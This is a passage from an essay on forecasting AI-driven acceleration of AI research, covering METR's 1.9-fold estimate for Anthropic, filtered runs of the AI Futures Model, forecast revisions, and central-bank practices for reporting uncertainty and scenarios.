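That interval is based on one method of analysis. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the method, including the assumptions about how hard each benchmark is. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 that it gets with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

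The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR rejects a jump as the whole explanation. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on LessWrong, found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits METR's graph quite well. Forecasters need to know which description is right, because a one-off jump won't happen again.

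METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the evidence behind these judgements about causes, so outsiders mainly have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure, although they can examine a published curve for the 1.9.

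Tadepalli, an economist who at first largely endorsed the findings, has since become less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that part of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. If he is right, AI's share may be well below 80 percent.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

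Lifland and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI alone, combining METR's 1.9 with its 80 percent. The result depends slightly on what "80 percent of the acceleration" means. If it means 80 percent of the added pace, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply, the 80 percent applies to the logarithm of 1.9, and AI's contribution is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67.

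| Overall pace | AI's share | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 80% | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the 95 percent interval) | 80% | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 80% | 2.44 | 2.28 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 80% | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.38 |

A modeller can use either method, since the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in the pace and in AI's share. Timing is a bigger problem, because the pace of 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80 percent figure describes October 2026. If the pace rose during the year, it is now above 1.9, and the 1.7 is too low for November even if both of METR's numbers are right.

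History matching shows how much this observation can rule out. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. The next table applies that standard deviation to the figure of 1.7, ignoring any doubt about AI's share, and scores four possible runs of a model.

| Pace due to AI in the run | Score with no model error | Score with a model error of 0.1 |
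|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (AI gives no help) | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A model error of 0.1 means that the model is typically off by about 10 percent, which is not a pessimistic assumption. With that allowance, even a run in which AI gives no help passes the usual cut-off. METR's other evidence makes that run implausible, but the benchmark figures alone don't rule it out. Keeping only the runs close to 1.7 would treat that reading as much more exact than it is.

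### The filtered forecast

Even under Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive of the three authors', the chance of a figure of 1.7 or higher was less than 4 percent. The modellers could calculate this afterwards because they had saved the August distributions.

Lifland and colleagues then kept the existing equations and parameter distributions, and selected the runs that matched the new estimate. They forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029. The median date in the filtered runs was February 2027.

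Simpler calculations gave later dates. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allowed for uncertain parameters. Extending employees' own reports of their uplift gave mid-2028. The filtered runs are faster partly because they include further acceleration as AI takes over more research. They also start from a higher level. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

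Adding a second observation moved the filtered forecast later. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI to have multiplied the pace by 1.2 in May, AI's contribution grew more slowly in the runs that passed the filter. That contribution is the part of the multiplier above 1, so a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is an increase from 0.2 to 0.7, or a doubling every 3.3 months. A run at 1.1 in May would have had to double its contribution every 2.1 months to reach 1.7 by November. A single observation fixes the level of a curve but leaves its slope largely unconstrained, so dates from a filter that uses only one warrant particular caution.

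### Runs from the tail

The filtered runs come from a part of the distribution that the modellers had thought very unlikely. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7, and fewer still would be close to it. More computing time can produce more runs, but the modellers will still have given little thought to the shape of the distribution in that region. People who choose a parameter's range usually consider its middle and perhaps its 10th and 90th percentiles. They seldom ask which unusual combinations of parameters are more plausible than others.

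Suppose the predicted acceleration is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parameters, AI's coding skill and its research taste. If both have the same spread, fitting them to a reading higher than predicted raises each by the same amount on average. If the modeller had given research taste twice the spread, it would receive 80 percent of the increase, because the parameters share the increase in proportion to their variances. In the AI Futures Model, research taste continues to speed up progress after AI has automated all coding. Attributing the high reading to taste therefore gives a faster forecast than attributing it to coding, and the reading of 1.7 isn't enough to determine which is correct.

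In August, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results make the filtered runs' high starting level more believable, but they are not entirely new evidence, because Lifland and Halstead had already used P-Zero's work when they set their taste parameters.

Filtering also assumes that the equations are right, and a surprise of this size is a reason to doubt them. Suppose that in August a modeller saw a 10 percent chance that the equations were badly wrong, and a 40 percent chance of a reading this high if they were. The probability of wrong equations and a high reading is then 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percent. The probability of sound equations and a high reading is at most 0.9 × 0.04, or 3.6 percent. The reading therefore raises the chance that the equations are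 wrong from 10 percent to at least 53 percent. Allowing for a misleading measurement would lower both figures. The February 2027 median applies only if the equations are sound.

The observation also doesn't test the model's later stages. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect slow progress mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to superhuman ability in every field. That step may depend on collecting data outside AI research. In a filtered model, the forecast for this stage changes because the equations link it to the earlier stages, and the sceptics dispute those links.

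### Explanations for the miss

Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and different equations as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion. The explanation at the top of their list concerns coding by AI that is close to an Automated Coder. They also infer that recent points on the capability index have each increased uplift by a larger factor than earlier points did.

Davidson uses the same observation to test another part of the feedback loop. If extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments cannot be as severe a limit as some economists had proposed, though he adds that it may still become severe later. This argument depends on AI's labour being the main cause of the acceleration. If extra computing power caused much of it, as Tadepalli suspects, the observation is weaker evidence about how severe the limit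 is.

Some of the error may come from the model's inputs rather than its parameters or equations. In August, Halstead had warned that the input series did not fully account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", which might produce unusually fast progress in 2026. He also expected more investment in AI than he had expected in December, when the team last updated those series.

Other forecasters missed the acceleration too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's assessment. Checking the model against such documents as they appeared would have revealed the problem sooner than waiting for the next quarterly update.

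### Two earlier forecasts

Cotra's forecast of time horizons failed much faster. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She gave up the forecast seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours.

The measurement was only half of her median, but ten months remained. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, 12 hours would become 32 by the end of the year, and at one doubling every four months it would become 68. But the measurement was very uncertain. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the old pace would give only 14 hours.

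Cotra's January forecast was too low, but the guess of over 100 hours that replaced it in March may have been too large a correction. The time horizon measured in November was about a working week, which is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and well short of 100 hours. It would have to more than double within weeks to reach 100 hours by the new year, although measurements at this length are unreliable and newer models may do better.

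The AI Futures Project checks *AI 2027* by comparing actual changes in various measures with the changes predicted in the scenario. In August 2026, the group estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and how they were combined. For that update, it dropped some older predictions and began to grade uplift from public and internal models separately. It also lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, which made progress on that measure look much slower than on the others.

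Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues found that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. They used a model to reproduce the rough trend of *AI 2027*, and that trend reaches a pace of 1.7 only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网. The August figure averages many measures and the November one concerns a single quantity, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But uplift was among the measures furthest behind in August, and the closely related effect on the pace of progress was ahead in November. Research can hardly have changed that much in three months, so most of the difference must come from better information or a different way of measuring.

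Most forecasts by other people over the same period underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. This doesn't show that company leaders will be right about the next 18 months, because all these forecasts concerned the same burst of progress. They are closer to one test than to many, and whoever happened to expect the fastest progress did best.

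### Learning or overfitting

The AI Futures Model and its authors' forecasts have changed four times in a year.

| Revision | Effect | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding moves 3 to 5 years later | New equations, with less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New parameter values |
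| August 2026 | The same median moves to November 2027 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moves from about the end of 2028 to 2027 | METR's assessment, used in a filter and in simple extrapolations |

Some of this is clearly learning, since the December revision corrected real faults such as the omission of diminishing returns. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of that delay to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before full automation, and the November estimate suggests that those expectations had become too low. Correcting one error can make a forecast worse if another error had been cancelling it, so modellers should judge a correction by whether the new equation is better justified, and judge the forecast separately.

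Frequent revision is not itself a fault, because a forecaster who uses all the available evidence will revise often. But nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The three revisions of 2026 all brought the dates closer, which might mean the authors were reacting too slowly to the evidence. However, if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

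Modellers can also test whether their revisions are too large. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that when a rational forecaster starts at 50 percent, the squared changes in probability should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. Five swings of 25 percentage points total 0.31. A forecaster whose totals are too high across many questions is reacting to noise. To use this test, modellers need to publish probabilities for the same events at every revision, which is difficult when the milestones keep changing, as they did here between August and November.

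Overfitting is a serious risk in a model with 33 parameters, because many combinations of them can reproduce one new number. Testing the revised model on data that wasn't used to revise it is the way to detect overfitting. If AI's contribution continues to double every 3.3 months, it will multiply the pace of progress by an average of 2.4 over the six months to May 2027, and by about 3.5 at the end of that period. If progress instead jumped once to a faster, steady rate, the multiplier will stay near 1.7. With a measurement as precise as METR's, averages of 2.4 and 1.7 would be about two standard deviations apart.

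The modellers should publish the filtered and unfiltered models' predictions for that measurement before it arrives. If the unfiltered model gave the outcome a higher probability than the filtered one did, the filter probably fitted noise in the November reading. If both gave it a low probability, the equations need to change.

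## Reporting results and their uncertainty

Readers of a model's result need to know what it is conditional on, how wide the range is, how good the evidence is and what the model leaves out. In the filtered forecast by Lifland and colleagues, for example, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. That date is conditional on the model's equations and on AI having multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. The median alone doesn't show how widely the dates vary. Outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind the 1.7, and the model leaves out a possible shortage of training data.

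Stating the condition precisely also makes a forecast easier to judge afterwards. In August 2021, the Bank of England greatly underestimated the inflation of late 2022. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examines such errors, and Alan Taylor's speech *Central reservations* (2026) summarises the finding that energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, together with other global factors, explain much of the peak error. Bank staff could show this because they knew which energy prices the forecast had assumed and could rerun the models with the actual ones. Modellers of AI could do the same in 2030 by entering the actual share of tasks that AI affects and checking whether the model then gives the actual wages.

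### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for how probable an outcome is and another for how good the evidence is. Each term on the likelihood scale stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
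| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates confidence on a five-level scale, from very low to very high, by judging the evidence and how consistent it is. Confidence is not a probability. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a model that gives some event a 95 percent chance.

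When the IPCC gives a likelihood without a confidence level, its rules let readers assume that confidence is high or very high. An AI modeller who uses "likely" without following that rule can mislead readers. If most of a model's parameters are judgements, a 90 percent result from a Monte Carlo simulation needs a confidence level too, as in "90 percent in the model, with low confidence".

Readers also misjudge words that stand for probabilities. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words were meant to convey. The answers were too close to 50 percent, even among people who had the table converting the words to numbers. A later study in 24 countries found the same pattern, but readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were printed beside the words. Writing "very unlikely (under 10 percent)"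 is therefore safer than writing "very unlikely" and putting a table in an appendix.

Nobody can score a forecast fairly if its probability is unclear, and statements about AI often use probability words without a table that defines them. Redwood Research tried to work out what probability Anthropic attached to a prediction about AI in early 2027. Some of Anthropic's statements used "we expect", which suggests more than 50 percent, while others used "could", which might mean only more than 25 percent.

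### Numeric ranges and trust

Modellers who report their uncertainty may lose little of their readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people. Participants read a short text containing a figure, either alone, with a numeric range, or with only a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. In one text, UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

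In a 2023 international experiment with 10,519 people, John Kerr and colleagues found that giving a numeric range around Covid-19 statistics slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Saying that the number was uncertain without saying by how much could reduce trust in both, though the effect varied between countries. Charlotte Dries and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who knew from the start that a finding was uncertain lost less trust when it later changed. This matters for models that their authors revise every few months.

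These experiments mostly used statistics and research findings, not results whose range the modellers had chosen, but they still support giving numbers rather than a general warning. When the evidence shows only the direction of an effect, the modeller can report the lowest and highest results from a set of runs and label the range as one that comes from assumptions and has no probability attached.

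### Fan charts and the Bernanke review

A fan chart shows a central forecast surrounded by shaded bands, each of which should contain a stated share of outcomes. The bands usually widen with time, and they can be wider on one side to show that the risks are lopsided. The Bank of England introduced fan charts for inflation in 1996.

In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes his view that fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and receive little public attention. He recommended that the Bank eliminate them, put less emphasis on its central forecast and regularly publish alternative scenarios.

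In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (2025), Aikman, Bidder and colleagues found that the Bank's fan charts for inflation were fairly well calibrated and those for economic growth were less so. Taylor, who sits on the Bank's interest-rate committee, thinks the fan itself was sound but that the Bank confused matters by mixing statistics on past errors with ad hoc judgement. This problem would be worse in a fan chart for a scenario model of AI, because the modellers have few past errors to use. The bands would mostly show the parameter ranges they chose, and the caption should explain this.

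The Bank of England began publishing explicit scenarios in November 2025. In April 2026, with energy prices highly uncertain because of conflict in the Middle East, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast. Former members of its rate-setting committee told Central Banking that they still preferred the scenario-based approach (*BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*). By November, the Bank was again publishing a central projection, alongside two scenarios.

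Taylor had criticised the April format in June because the scenarios differed both in energy prices and in how strongly wages and other prices responded, so readers couldn't separate the two effects. He filled in the rest of the three-by-three grid to separate them. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues change eight assumptions at once, too many for a full grid, but even one mixed case is informative. With the extreme scenario's affected tasks and gain per use but the modest scenario's diffusion, the four-factor formula gives a productivity gain of 4.8 percent instead of 14.4.

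### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Leaving probabilities off scenarios avoids claiming knowledge that nobody has. In April 2025, the Bank of Canada published two scenarios without a baseline or relative probabilities because it thought uncertainty about US trade policy would make any baseline falsely precise. Korinek and colleagues likewise present their scenarios as a way to compare assumptions rather than as predictions.

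But readers who see scenarios without probabilities tend to supply their own. Taylor repeats the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that people may wrongly take the middle of three scenarios as the central forecast. In April, the Bank's usual method would have given a path between the mildest scenario and the middle one. The most severe scenario used energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets, so a reader who gave each scenario a one-in-three chance would have greatly overestimated its probability. Taylor also argues that if a central bank doesn't give a central view, markets and commentators will provide one.

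Readers can easily mistake a share of survey respondents for a probability. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's online version of the economic model, lets visitors enter their own assumptions, calls these "predictions", and compares them with other people's. It reports that around 10 percent of survey respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario. Visitors who see no other percentage may take this to mean that the scenario has a 10 percent chance. If every respondent gave the extreme scenario a 30 percent chance but expected a milder one, the share would be zero.

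An interactive explorer is good at showing how a result responds to its inputs, but it can hide the uncertainty in anything the visitor isn't asked about. For example, Anthropic's five questions don't cover the supply of capital, which determines whether the average wage rises or falls in the extreme scenario.

Modellers who have a view about probabilities should publish it separately from the model and label it as judgement. The probability should apply to a range of outcomes, such as GDP more than 20 percent above its path without AI, because the economy has practically no chance of following any exact path. Modellers who don't want to give probabilities can at least say whether one scenario is closest to what they expect. They can also publish disagreements. Anthropic, for example, reports that some economists who reviewed its model saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment,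 while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### Weighting scenarios against a distribution

A method from central banking offers something between bare scenarios and direct probabilities. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, start with a reference distribution, which gives the probability of every outcome but doesn't explain what would cause it. They turn each scenario into a distribution of its own, then choose the weights that make the combined scenarios match the reference as closely as possible:

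f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + αⱼpⱼ(y)

Here y is the outcome, p₀ is the baseline, the other p's are the alternative scenarios, and the weights α add up to 1.

They tried this on the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, the month the recession began. In one scenario, "Credit Crunch", the economy shrank by 0.4 percent in 2008. The New York Fed's staff gave a 25 percent chance of negative growth, while professional forecasters in a survey gave 7 percent. The "Credit Crunch" scenario received a weight of 0.24 with the staff's forecast as the reference and 0.01 with the survey.

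Those weights measure how much each scenario helps to reproduce the reference, compared with the other scenarios available. They are generally not probabilities, because that would require everything to come from the same model and the scenarios' assumptions to cover every possibility exactly once. The 0.24 also reflects a rule that no scenario may outweigh the baseline. The baseline, the credit crunch and two optimistic scenarios all have this weight, so the rule probably lowered some of their weights.

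How closely the weighted scenarios match the reference distribution can be more useful to know than the weights. Even with the best weights, the 2007 scenarios overlapped with the New York Fed's distribution by only 69 percent, compared with 58 percent for the baseline alone. None of the scenarios included a severe enough recession. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) similarly warns that a set without more extreme cases can understate the risks.

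Modellers of AI have no reference distribution with a comparable record. Korinek and colleagues could use the results they calculated from 3,259 people's survey answers, but the weights would then describe public opinion. The exercise could still reveal gaps between scenarios. Their substantial scenario raises GDP by 8.3 percent and their extreme one by 32 percent, so a reference distribution with much of its probability around 20 percent would be a reason to add a scenario between them.

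### The year in AI 2027's title

Publishing a full distribution doesn't prevent confusion if the headline uses only one point from it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the scenario in *AI 2027* as their best guess and predictive accuracy as their goal. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later.

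The most likely date and the median date differ because progress can take much longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 uses a lognormal distribution with a median of four years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm. The most likely date is May 2027, the median is April 2029 and the mean is late 2030. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 32 percent, so the forecaster can correctly report that 2027 is the most likely year and that arrival will probably come later.

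A narrative scenario has to date its events, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. The median and the chance of arrival by the end of the chosen year should appear beside the title from the start, because many people will never see a later correction.

### How the news reported METR's estimate

METR's assessment of Anthropic contained several hedges that a summary could easily omit. METR judged the pace to be about twice what it had been, but only for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The figure of 1.9 and its 95 percent interval came from a separate calculation based on benchmarks.

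The Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) presented the statistical estimate separately from the judgement. The table compares these with two other accounts.

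| Account | Main figure | Limit to well-specified tasks | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Huamani | Around 2 | Later in the article | None |
| Lorica | Roughly 2 | In the same sentence | 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, 1.4 with other companies |
| EconoTimes | 1.9 | In the body of the article | All of METR's main ranges |
| Mowshowitz's summary | Roughly 2 | Not in the summary sentence | 1.3 to 3, labelled "CI" |

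Chan and Huamani reported that METR's team had some internal disagreements and that the figure might be too high, but they gave no range, so readers couldn't tell by how much. Mowshowitz kept the range but changed its meaning by labelling it a "CI", which stands for confidence interval, the product of a statistical procedure. A modeller who encoded 1.3 to 3 as a 95 percent interval would put the chance of a pace above 4 times at only about 0.05 percent, which METR's wording doesn't justify.

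Readers and journalists often copy a single sentence, so one sentence should give the number, its scope and its range. An example is "METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times."

### Model sentences for each class of support

The same principle applies to a model's inputs. Each of these sentences shows how far the evidence goes and where the modellers' choice begins.

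| Class of support | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Value, quantity itself | Cognitive occupations made up 62 percent of US employment in 2025, according to the Current Population Survey. |
| Value, proxy | Workers spend about 14 percent of their time on tasks with significant Claude use, and the model uses this figure for the share of tasks that any AI affects. |
| Scale only | AI could affect some tens of percent of all tasks by 2030. The model uses 30 percent, but 20 or 50 would fit the evidence too. |
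| Direction only | Workers displaced by AI will probably find it harder to change occupation than job-seekers did in 2010–19. The modellers chose to make it twice as hard, and no source gives the size of the difference. |
| Judgement alone | The modellers assume that employers advertise a quarter of the missing jobs each month. They have no data on this. |

The phrase "consistent with the literature" is a poor substitute for any of these sentences, because a source can fit many different values equally well.

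### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose a press release based on Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario claims that "AI will push unemployment among knowledge workers to 17.9 percent by 2030".

Using the word "will" presents a scenario as a forecast. The first correction is to state the scenario's main conditions: AI affects half of all tasks, people use it on 60 percent of the relevant occasions, it usually works alone, and it creates no new tasks for people.

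The next step is to replace 17.9 percent with a range. The result is about 3 percent if wages adjust immediately, 18 percent if half of the wage gap remains after a year, and 24 percent if nine tenths remains. These figures come from different assumptions, so the range has no probability attached.

Anyone reporting the claim should also state its weakest important input, which here is the assumption that changing occupation is about four times as hard as it was in 2010–19. Evidence supports an increase in difficulty, but the modellers chose its size.

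Finally, the press release should mention omissions that could change the answer, with their direction if it is known. Korinek and colleagues leave out the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which would raise unemployment further. They also leave out policy responses, which could lower it. The corrected version is longer, but a journalist could still use it:

One scenario assumes that AI affects half of all tasks by 2030, that people use it for most of those tasks, and that it usually works alone and creates no new tasks for people. Modelled unemployment among knowledge workers is then 18 to 24 percent, or about 3 percent if wages adjust immediately. The modellers assumed that changing occupation would be about four times as hard as in 2010–19, but the evidence shows only that it would probably be harder. The model leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their jobs and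 any government response.

### Rounding and marking judgement

A digit is worth printing only if it would stay the same under another defensible value of an important assumption. Anthropic's explorer gives the extreme scenario's GDP gain as 32.4 percent, although the modellers chose round numbers for many of the inputs. Changing diffusion in 2030 from 0.60 to 0.55 would lower the productivity gain in the four-factor formula from 14.4 to 13.2 percent. "About a third" is precise enough for the GDP gain. Modellers should round only the published figure and keep the full digits in the calculations and data files so that others can reproduce the results.

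Rounding needs more care near a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a confidential version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Less than 2" is true of 1.97 but would also be true of 1.2, so "about 2, possibly higher" would have been more informative.

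In a table, a column showing whether each value is measured, a proxy or assumed is clearer than a footnote, because people copy rows without their footnotes. In a chart, the modeller can draw measured points as solid dots, proxies as hollow dots and assumed values as crosses, with a solid line up to the last observation and a dashed line after it. Statistical intervals and ranges across scenarios need different shading, because readers will probably mistake a single combined band for a confidence interval.

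Modellers should also state what evidence would change each important number, including the measurement, the date and how they would respond. For example, they might write, "If a mid-2027 survey shows workers using AI on 19 percent of relevant occasions instead of 16, we will raise the central value for 2030 from 40 percent towards 60." Readers can then tell which news should change their view of the result and check whether the modellers kept to the rule. They can do neither if the modellers promise only to update the model as new data arrive.
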